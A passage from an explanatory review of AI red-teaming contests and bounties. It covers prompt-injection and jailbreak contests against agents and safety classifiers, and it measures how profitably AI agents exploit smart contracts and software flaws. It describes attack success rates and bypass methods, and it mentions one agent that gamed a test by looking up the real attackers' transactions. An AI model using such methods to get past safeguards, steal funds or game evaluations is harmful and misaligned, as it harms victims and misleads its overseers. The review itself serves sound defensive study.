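Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability rather than real-world attack frequencies". They reason that real attackers would know less about the conversation and the agent's tools.

The contest doesn't measure how often agents come to harm in practice. That depends on how many people plant malicious text and how often agents read it, and a contest artificially creates both conditions. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low attack success rate matters for an agent that handles thousands of outside inputs a day, but the contest didn't measure how many of those inputs would be malicious.

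The claim of an upper bound is harder to defend. It is reasonable if it means that the same people would have done worse with less information. But if it means a limit on how often a single-turn attack can work, it conflicts with the researchers' own follow-up experiment. They reran 2,679 of the successful texts on all the models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% worked, compared with 8.5% of attempts in the contest. On Opus 4.5, 2.5% worked, five times its contest rate. Some of the texts had originally worked on the model being tested, which raises these figures somewhat. But the 44 texts that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.

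The contest's average success rate understates the risk from an attacker who has one of those 44 texts, because it includes thousands of failed attempts by beginners and attempts by others who hadn't yet found such a text. Success depended heavily on a few people. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Real attackers would not see the whole conversation, but they could copy a text like that.

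An automated attacker has since outperformed the human contestants. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trains to find prompt injections, using about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI recreated the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while people had succeeded in a small share of them.

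These are rates per scenario, so the 84% should not be compared with the contest's 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. The per-scenario comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the human attackers, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest partway through and drew fewer attempts than any other model, but the gap is still large. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, but its results show that the contestants were far from the limit of what single-turn attacks could do.

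The contest's figures also depend on the restrictions placed on attackers. Dziemian and colleagues limit their claim to single-turn attacks, so a successful multi-turn attack would not contradict it. A company whose agent holds long exchanges with outsiders, or reads dozens of pages that an attacker could have edited, can't treat the figures as an upper limit on attack success. They are better read as the average success of one group of attackers who knew a lot about their targets but had few ways to reach them.

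### LLMail-Inject

LLMail-Inject, a contest that Microsoft and its partners ran from December 2024 to February 2025, gave attackers almost the opposite mix of information. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, contestants emailed a simulated user whose AI assistant could read and send messages. They won a level if the email made the assistant do something the user had not asked for. Microsoft told them which defences they faced but did not let them see what the assistant wrote.

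The four defences were Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues also tested; Prompt Shields, a filter that scans text for attacks; TaskTracker, which looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity; and another language model used as a judge. Some levels combined all four. Each level used one scenario, one defence or combination of defences, and one of two models, Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o-mini. The scenarios differed in how many emails the assistant read, where the attacker's email came among them, and whether the assistant was certain to retrieve it. Some also required the attacker to extract data from the inbox.

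Teams competing for a $10,000 prize pool made 370,724 submissions, or about 1,650 for each of the 224 teams. The two leading teams solved 36 levels each, and the next two solved 35. Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a success rate per submission, so the result can't be compared with Gray Swan's 3.2%. The solved levels do show that skilled people could get past known defences without seeing a single response, so hiding an agent's output can't be relied on to protect it.

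The winner, who competed alone, would have liked to read the assistant's responses because "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". This is a good objection for products that anyone can open an account with. An attacker can practise there with full view of the responses and send the victim only the finished text, so hiding the responses makes the test easier on the defence than deployment would be. Hiding them is much more realistic when testing an internal company assistant that outsiders can't use.

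Telling attackers about the defences probably raised their success rates, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' single test of this condition. No comparable measurement shows the effect of letting attackers see responses in either contest, so it is unclear whether LLMail-Inject was harsher or milder overall than Gray Swan's contest. LLMail-Inject also used smaller models, added defences that Gray Swan left out, and paid less, so even matching success rates would not have isolated the effect of the information attackers had.

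In March 2025 Microsoft opened a second round, with $6,000 in prizes, that reused two of the scenarios with stronger defences. These included a blocklist meant to stop the first round's successful submissions and paraphrases of them. Attackers had to find new attacks because they could no longer reuse successful ones, the advantage that produced the near-100% result in Zou and colleagues' benchmark. A low attack success rate in such a round would show that the old attacks had stopped working, but it would be little evidence of how long the new defences would last once attackers had built up another collection of successful attacks.

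### The rounds of 2026

Gray Swan turned the injection contest into a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection used several of Gray Swan's tests on its model Beam, and the report shows how much test results still depend on the choice of attacker.

In Reflection's own test, one fixed attack text planted in an email or other tool output succeeded in 3.1% of 949 trials against Beam. A short instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in such material cut this to 0.3%. Several competing models scored 0.0% even without the instruction. Reflection cautions that the test used only one attack, which never adapts. It also commissioned tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few of Shade's injection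 attempts worked, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios.

On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far, a bounty called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize pool from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. According to Reflection, contestants attack production agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions in a real product. This removes one difference between the earlier contest and deployment, although the agents still work in simulated surroundings. Both accounts predate the end of the bounty, so neither reports results.

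When results appear, they will be hard to compare with those of 2025 because the prize pool is seven and a half times as large and the models and harnesses have changed. The attackers may have changed too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The leading contestant on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at getting around a model's rules. A lower success rate could therefore mean that agents have become safer or that fewer skilled people took part.

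A later contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, lists the contest's attack success rates per attempt, which range from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In totals that appear to belong to the same contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. Of those people, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once.

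The range is similar to the 0.5% to 8.5% of the injection contest a year earlier, but this doesn't show that models have failed to improve, because the contests differed. Hazard Hunt counts each user message as an attempt, whereas the injection contest allowed the attacker a single planted text. Hazard Hunt also tested newer models and, judging by its name, seems to have covered a wider range of harms. To measure progress, Gray Swan would need to retest some of the 2025 models alongside the new ones, with the same attackers and rules.

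## Paid attacks on jailbreak filters

In the late-2025 injection contest, developers switched off the filters that normally protect their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also paid people to attack models with the safeguards on.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters of the same name, which are two models that monitor a chatbot's conversations. One checks what the user sends, the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears, and either can block the exchange. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training examples for both classifiers. For instance, a constitution on chemical weapons permits explaining household chemicals and forbids helping someone obtain restricted ones.

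The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues reason that an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong.

### The private bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype for two months through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report security flaws). About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. It estimated that 183 participated actively, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

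Participants had to find one jailbreak that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another language model scored each answer against a list of expected points, and an answer passed if it got at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. It told participants how the system was built, and for most of the programme it let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

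None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues raised the standard to the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

One report did seem at first to contain answers to all ten questions, because a software error let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the deployment and not to the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the answers.

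The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because they calibrated it on self-reported hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 to people who answered surveys about their hours. Excluding the survey payments, bounties averaged about $19 per hour of attack, or $12 to $28 across the confidence interval.

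The payment threshold probably affected the result. Many of the highest-scoring answers contained the expected terms but little usable information, so some participants had in effect exploited the scoring method. Participants also had no financial reason to improve an answer once it had half the detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks "given sufficient incentives".

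### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded model, this time with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the demonstration and later its results, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people, 339, passed the first level, so the participant count probably leaves out everyone who failed it.

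Anthropic offered no prize at the start. On 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total, including unpromised awards to the two who missed the advertised prizes.

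People broke the demonstration in fewer hours than they had spent failing to break the prototype. Pay probably doesn't explain this, because the advertised prizes totaled $30,000, or about $8 per hour of attack. All four successes came after Anthropic announced the prizes, but also after several days of practice against a filter that never changed.

Feedback may better explain the difference. In the demonstration, participants could check answers repeatedly with an automated grader and get immediate results, while participants in the private bounty got one retry per report. Anthropic points out that a real criminal could check an answer only by following its instructions. It also says that in normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fix any weakness it found. The demonstration also had fewer questions, which covered one kind of weapon instead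 of four. The filter may also have been less strict, since Anthropic does not identify the version it used.

### The prototype and the usable version

The prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter this strict will stop many attacks just because it blocks so much, and nobody could sell a chatbot that refused so many ordinary requests. Sharma and colleagues then built two less strict versions.

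| Version | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% | Roughly 90% (estimate) | Paid attackers | No universal jailbreak |
| Improved version | About 1.74% | Lower than the prototype's | Replay of queries from the bounty | Fewer successes than against the prototype |
| Chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 23.7% | 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks | 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers |

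Anthropic says the prototype used a lot of computing power but gives no figure. The 90% in the table is a rough estimate based on Sharma and colleagues' method for the chemical-weapons version. The prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, and an average exchange has about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, having classifiers of that size read the whole exchange again adds about 89% to the cost. The later versions used a smaller model as the classifier.

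The effect on chemistry questions was larger than the overall 0.38-point increase. In chats about chemistry, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of harmless queries that the model itself had not refused. On a set of very hard chemistry exam questions, they blocked 26%.

The prototype's result shows that a very cautious filter can hold out against a couple of hundred motivated people, but not that the usable version would. The usable version was tested on attacks that a program had written in advance, some of them specifically to get past classifiers, and nothing in that test could react to a refusal. Nasr and colleagues' retest of twelve defences showed how misleading such results can be. The replay has the same weakness, and Sharma and colleagues warn that it may not be representative because the participants had been attacking a different system.

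Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to attack a newer pair of classifiers that had the same basic design and refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Across 695,000 queries, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each one. The guarded model, some of the questions and the top prize had all changed since the prototype, so the lower refusal rate may not be why the attacks succeeded. Still, the prototype's clean record did not predict the result for a filter that refused few enough requests to be usable.

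### OpenAI's shared bounty

Anthropic's programmes paid attackers for what they achieved individually. OpenAI used a different payment rule in a test of the "instruction hierarchy", the principle that a model should obey its operator over its user when their instructions conflict. For example, an operator might tell a model never to reveal a PIN, and the user might then try to extract it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on such conflicts, which are not requests for dangerous knowledge. They then had 127 remote workers in the United States attack the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked each answer for violations.

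Each worker received base pay and ten assignments, each of which paired one of the three systems with one of 19 types of task. OpenAI funded a separate pot for each pairing, putting in $30 for every worker assigned to it. Most pairings had 17 workers and therefore a $510 pot, which the workers who succeeded shared.

Under this rule, a success pays more when the target is harder. At the average rates in the test, about six of 17 workers would succeed against the original model and receive $85 each, while about two would succeed against the trained model and receive $255 each. Workers therefore had a reason to persist against harder targets and to keep their methods to themselves. OpenAI wanted both, because sharing attacks would have made individual workers look more capable than they were. The results therefore describe people working alone, whereas real attackers share methods.

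| System | Assignments | Average attempts per assignment | Success per assignment | Published success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The share of assignments in which a worker got through at least once fell by a factor of three after training. The success rate per attempt fell fivefold, from about 1.1% for the original model to about 0.22% for the trained one. The two measures differ because workers tried more often against the trained model, which offset part of the training's effect. If every attempt on the trained model had a 0.22% chance of success, a worker would get through at least once about 7% of the time with 33 attempts and about 11% with 52. A test that stopped everyone at 33 attempts would probably have made the training look more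 effective.

The published rates per attempt are higher than the ones from this division. One likely reason is that the published rates are averages of the rates for individual assignments, which gives extra weight to quick successes. For example, if one worker succeeds on the tenth try and another fails 90 times, together they have one success in 100 attempts (1%), but the average of their two rates (10% and 0%) is 5%.

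Guo and colleagues take the rise from 33 attempts to 52 as a sign that workers put in more effort. Some of the rise may have happened because fewer workers succeeded, since a worker who succeeds has little reason to continue. The larger share of the pot may also have contributed. With the monitor running, workers averaged only 43 attempts even though still fewer of them succeeded, so some probably gave up sooner. The monitor's benefit is also uncertain, because it is estimated from roughly 19 successes with the monitor and 31 without it.

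### What prize rules encourage

Attackers look for whatever the rules pay for, and several common rules steer them away from things that a developer would want to know.

| Rule | Example | What it encourages | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first success wins | Anthropic's public demonstration | Speed and secrecy | Later, different attacks |
| Each distinct break counts | Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest | Moving on to unbroken targets | How often a known attack works |
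| Shortest successful text wins | Nasr and colleagues' contest | Refining an attack after it works | Long attacks |
| Winners share a pot | OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy test | Persistence on hard targets | Attacks that people develop together |
| Universal jailbreaks earn most | Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons bounties | General methods | Jailbreaks that answer only some questions |

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed by the last rule, which made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because an attack that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's private bounty did pay for such attacks, so his objection applies more to the headline result than to the incentives.

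Sharma and colleagues defend the focus on universal jailbreaks with a simple calculation. They assume an amateur must complete a series of steps, each of which works 95% of the time with full detail from an unguarded model and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they also assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The average chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. For a process of 50 steps, the chance of completing them all is about 8% without the classifiers and 0.0002% with them.

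The model treats steps as independent and allows no retries, though Sharma and colleagues accept that real amateurs could recover from some mistakes. The model also gives some support to Willison's objection, because the classifiers offer only slight protection against a trained chemist who lacks just one step. That person would have a 77% chance of success with the classifiers and 95% without them.

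For its 2026 classifiers, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks than for those that answered fewer questions. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for every additional answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, because participants had previously earned nothing extra for going beyond 50%. Participants received earlier questions and their scoring lists to practise on, which Cunningham and colleagues found improved the quality of submissions.

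OpenAI's biology bounties have relied even more on a single large prize. *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept both prizes and added that the winning prompt must not set off moderation. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and listed only the $25,000 prize, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

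A discretionary award for partial success is a weak incentive because people can't know in advance what they will earn. Someone who has answered three of five questions and sees no way to answer the other two may reasonably stop and report nothing. The ban on triggering moderation makes the test more realistic in one way, since a real attacker would also want to go unnoticed. But with the ban, a lack of winners could reflect good detection, good refusals or both.

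### What bounties exclude

OpenAI opened a broader safety bounty in March 2026. It covers agents that an attacker's text can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions such as bans. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, the bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to occasional private programmes such as the biology bounties. It also excludes general breaches of content policy that have no effect on safety or abuse, and flaws that are widely known or easy to find.

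These exclusions keep OpenAI from paying repeatedly for the same trick. They also make the number of accepted reports a poor measure of how easy the products are to misuse, because the count leaves out widely known flaws, which criminals can exploit most easily. Microsoft's red team concluded that real adversaries are more likely to use simple attacks.

Reports of a hijacked agent must show harmful behaviour that can be reproduced at least half of the time. This makes the reports easier to verify, but an attacker can succeed with a far less reliable injection. One that works one time in 20 would still be useful to someone who can email thousands of users.

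### Whether more money finds more flaws

None of these programmes varied pay alone, so they can't show how much more participants would find for a larger prize. When Anthropic raised its top reward to $35,000, it also changed the classifiers, half of the questions and the way participants reached the model. Participants found serious flaws (jailbreaks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions) at almost the same rate before and after, about nine per million queries. The extra money may have made no difference, or it may have drawn out better attacks that the new classifiers stopped.

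In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the prize for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. Again, the target and the terms of access changed along with the prize. A clean experiment would randomly assign attackers to different prizes for breaking the same model, with the same questions, feedback and time. It would have to track how many people took part, how long they persisted and how many succeeded, since a larger prize could attract better attackers or make the same ones try for longer.

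OpenAI's $50,000 prize is hard to compare with what a real attacker might gain. Someone who wants a biological weapon is not after money, so no bounty matches that motive. For someone who would sell a jailbreak, the comparison depends on the number of buyers. At a hypothetical $100 per customer, the seller would need 500 customers to match the prize, and would have to find them before OpenAI blocked the jailbreak. A bounty hunter is paid once, but faces much less legal risk.

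That difference in risk is one reason to expect legal pay to attract different people than crime does. A bounty hunter can put a win on a CV, and Anthropic published the names of the demonstration's winners. The programmes also select for honesty. Anthropic had a language model score applicants to its private bounty on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers. OpenAI asks for a name, affiliation and experience, and makes participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. A larger prize may persuade more security professionals to take part, but it won't attract a thief who works from stolen accounts and would never apply.

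This matters more when nobody wins a bounty than when someone does, because a jailbreak works the same way whoever types it, but an unclaimed bounty may not have attracted the people most able or most determined to break the system. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in the $35,000 programme found no universal jailbreak in one version of the classifiers, but expert red teamers working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

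## Attacks measured by profit: smart contracts and software bugs

A developer decides how much a bounty pays, but a thief can take whatever the target holds. A success rate doesn't measure that amount. An agent that steals $100,000 from one target out of ten is far more dangerous than one that steals $50 from each of nine, or $450 in total, even though the first has a 10% success rate and the second has 90%. The success rate also leaves out what the attack cost.

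Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put both into a simple formula for attackers who want money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

For most software, a tester would have to guess the profit per victim, but with smart contracts the tester can measure it. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency without human involvement. They run on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Anyone can copy the blockchain as it stood at a past moment and run new transactions on the copy, so a tester can let an agent attack the copy and add up the cryptocurrency it takes. The same transactions always give the same result, which is why *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) calls blockchains a natural platform for testing agents.

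### How SCONE-bench counts stolen money

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, published SCONE-bench. It contains 405 smart contracts from the public catalogue DefiHackLabs that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The researchers used three language models to filter out attacks that an agent could not carry out, such as thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing keys. They decided cases by hand when the models' answers differed.

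For each case, the agent received the contract's source code, a copy of the blockchain, 60 minutes and a million units of the blockchain's own currency to trade with. It succeeded if it gained at least 0.1 units. The researchers converted the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. An agent that stole an obscure token first had to sell it on the simulated exchanges, so the gain includes the loss from selling in a market with few buyers.

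With eight tries per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took a simulated $550.1 million. Because the models' training data may have included reports of famous thefts, Xiao and colleagues separately counted contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. They put the end date at 1 June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 March 2025 for the other models. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts in this group (56%) and took up to $4.6 million.

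The success rate was slightly higher on the later contracts, but the average amount taken per contract tested was a tenth as large. The researchers found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much a contract held at the time, and hardly at all on how complex its code was.

Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million total. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of its 20 later contracts for $3.7 million, about $3.5 million of it from a single contract. Without that contract, its success rate would have fallen only from 65% to 63%, but its revenue would have fallen to roughly $0.2 million. GPT-5 took only $1.12 million from the same contract, but a success rate counts both exploits equally.

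A training cutoff doesn't stop an agent from looking up hints during a test. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a similar test in which an agent at first produced profitable attacks in 10 of 20 past cases. The testers then found that it had looked up the real attackers' transactions, which were recorded on the blockchain after the moment the test was meant to represent.

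### A profit of $218

Every contract in SCONE-bench is already known to be vulnerable, but a real attacker must also pay to search contracts that have no flaws. The benchmark therefore can't show whether an attack is profitable, so Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on new contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation.

The study selected contracts from the 9.4 million deployed on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. It kept the 2,849 that implemented a standard kind of token, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges. With one try per contract, each agent found two new flaws, with combined takings of $3,694, and running GPT-5 cost $3,476.

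The profit was therefore $218, or $109 per flaw. On average, the agent took $1.30 per contract scanned and spent $1.22. If computing had cost just over 6% more, the scan would have made a loss. The researchers reported costs only for GPT-5, which they chose because it was cheaper to run than Sonnet 4.5, so the Sonnet scan may well have lost money.

The table shows how the result would change under other assumptions. The last two rows are approximate because the researchers rounded the value of the larger flaw.

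| Case | Takings | Model cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $3,694 | $3,476 | $218 |
| Computing costs 10% more | $3,694 | $3,824 | −$130 |
| Computing costs half as much | $3,694 | $1,738 | $1,956 |
| The agent misses the smaller flaw | $2,500 | $3,476 | −$980 |
| The agent finds the larger flaw in June, when the contract held most | $20,200 | $3,476 | $16,700 |

The scan's profit depends as much on luck as on price. If flaws turn up at random at the rate of two per 2,849 contracts, another scan of the same size would find one or none about 41% of the time, and one flaw of average value would not cover the scan's cost. Xiao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept for profitable autonomous attacks, and two flaws are too few to show much more. They have good reasons to expect costs to fall. Their filters were simple, and better ones would let an attacker skip more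 of the contracts that have little chance of yielding a profit. The number of tokens that Anthropic's models needed for a successful attack also fell by about two-thirds in the six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

### When the weaker model earns more

The most capable model isn't always the most profitable one. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested six models with the same tools on 36 past thefts. On the 27 cases from an existing benchmark, premium models succeeded 54% of the time at $3.59 per attempt, while the cheapest succeeded about 16% of the time at one or two cents.

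Suppose that one contract in 1,000 has such a flaw, as Gervais and Zhou assume, and that attempts cost the same on sound and flawed contracts. Scanning 1,000 contracts then costs about $3,590 with a premium model and $20 with a cheap one. If the flawed contract yields $5,000, the premium model loses about $880 on average and the cheap one makes $780. Above roughly $9,300, the premium model earns more because its higher success rate is worth more than its extra computing cost. Ranking the models by success rate would put the premium model first in both cases.

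The researchers estimate that attackers break even when a flaw is worth $6,000, which is consistent with the price of a premium model. Defenders who report the flaw for a bounty break even only when it is worth $60,000. This tenfold gap would make sense if a bounty pays about a tenth of what a thief could take.

These models and prices are from mid-2025, and prices still vary widely between models. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) ranks models on finding and fixing security bugs. As of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scores 77.9% at $5.11 per test and MiMo V2.6 Flash scores 75.4% at $0.05. At those prices, scanning 2,849 contracts would cost about $14,600 with Gemini or $140 with MiMo. The tasks are different, so this isn't a forecast for smart contracts, but it shows that the choice of model could determine whether a scan like Xiao and colleagues' made money.

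### Bug bounties as a price list

Ordinary software rarely holds money that a tester can count, so *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the awards that organisations paid to people who reported flaws. The benchmark has 25 real software systems and 40 flaws, with awards between $10 and $30,485.

Each flaw gives three tasks. In Detect, the agent receives the code and must find a flaw on its own. It must prove the flaw exists with an attack that works on the current version and fails once the flaw is fixed. In Exploit, the agent is told about the flaw and must demonstrate it. In Patch, it must repair the code without breaking anything else. Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The table gives the results for Detect.

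| Agent | Flaws found, of 40 | Awards | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 5 | $3,720 | $123 |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $1,350 | $185 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,025 | $203 |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 | $66 |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 |
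| Custom agent with o3 | 0 | $0 | $368 |

The Gemini agent found one flaw and earned more than the Claude 3.7 agent, which found two. DeepSeek-R1 also found one and made a $10 profit. o3 ranked first in OpenAI's own coding software but last in the researchers' simpler harness, where it also cost the most to run.

Agents did much better once someone had found the flaw for them. The highest success rates were 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 90% for repairing them. The highest total any agent earned for repairs was $14,422, less than half of the largest single award. If that award counted in full for a repair, no agent repaired that flaw, including those that repaired 36 of the 40.

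All these scores are out of date, since the agents ran on models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The method has a more lasting limitation, because an award shows only what a company paid to learn of a flaw. A criminal might make far more from the flaw, or nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore put no dollar value on the Exploit task, saying that the harm from an attack is harder to quantify.

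They also tried telling agents which general type of weakness to look for, which raised the total Detect awards across all eight agents from $9,700 to $18,705. Because the standard catalogue lists fewer than 1,000 types, they suggest an agent could use extra computing to try them all. That looks unprofitable at 2025 prices. The eight agents spent about $1,170 on Detect without the hint, and the 40 flaws cover 27 types. If each pass cost the same, even an attacker who knew to try only those 27 types would spend roughly $32,000, which is more than the $18,705 in awards.

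### Attacks that pay once labour is cheap

Criminals have usually had to choose between attacking many people in the same crude way and putting effort into a few rich targets. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could remove this choice. Understanding an unfamiliar program takes a person about as long whether it has a thousand users or a million, so attackers concentrate on popular software. Easy flaws remain in obscure programs because looking for them would not have been profitable. A model that can search a program for a few dollars could make these attacks profitable, and its mistakes matter less to a thief than to most of the model's other users. If 10% of attempted attacks fail because the model imagined a flaw, the thief loses about 10% of the takings.

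To test part of this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. This cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw.

Carlini and colleagues nonetheless judged such attacks unlikely to be profitable at the time. Companies with millions of users paid an average bounty of $501 for a common type of web flaw. If a flaw's value rose in proportion to the number of users, the same flaw in an extension with 1,000 users would be worth at most 50 cents, and the cost of finding it would have to fall 180-fold for an attack to break even. The assumption of proportional value is crude, but a fall of roughly this size would have a precedent. The researchers reported that GPT-4o mini cost a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at one of their other tasks, picking out passwords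 in a large archive of emails.

The $270 also leaves out human work. The model made the search cheap, but the researchers still checked all 54 reports themselves. If each report took an hour to check, at $50 an hour, the checking would have cost $2,700, ten times the model's bill.

### Newer models and larger sums

Scores on smart contracts have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark of 117 flaws from 40 audits, most of them from open auditing competitions. It scores detection partly by the audit rewards attached to each flaw. On its attack tasks, GPT-5 scored 33.3% and GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later, scored 71.0%. Newer models have already replaced both. Agents did worse at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and sometimes stopped looking after finding one. OpenAI notes that heavily used contracts get more scrutiny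 than those in the benchmark, and that its clean test blockchain leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing.

In May 2026, Anthropic reran SCONE-bench on 12 contracts whose exploits had become public that year. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release, exploited all 12 for a simulated $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount taken by Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5.

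That rate is somewhat uncertain because, with only 12 contracts, one extra success against a rich contract can add millions. The $35 million is also not comparable with the $4.6 million of 2025, since the contracts are different. Cheng and colleagues tested only their own company's models on these contracts, and they report the money taken but not the costs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) includes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of other security benchmarks.

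Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, report that an agent using GPT-5.5 took a simulated $57.4 million from 200 past cases, at a cost of $2.39 per case. It took an average of $287,000 per contract tested, compared with $1.30 in the scan of new contracts. GPT-5.5 is newer than the model used in that scan, which explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The 200 cases come from the catalogue that SCONE-bench uses, which lists only contracts that someone found worth robbing, and the model's training data may include accounts of some of them.

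### What simulated takings leave out

In a simulation the agent has no competitors, but in Xiao and colleagues' scan, other people found both flaws soon after the agents did. An attacker used one to steal about $1,000 four days later, and an anonymous rescuer recovered the money at risk from the other and returned it to its owners. Using data from past attacks, Gervais and Zhou estimated that a defender with their agent would have beaten the attacker 86% to 89% of the time if the agent spotted the flaw at once, and 6% to 21% of the time if it took a week. An attacker competing with another attacker would face the same time pressure.

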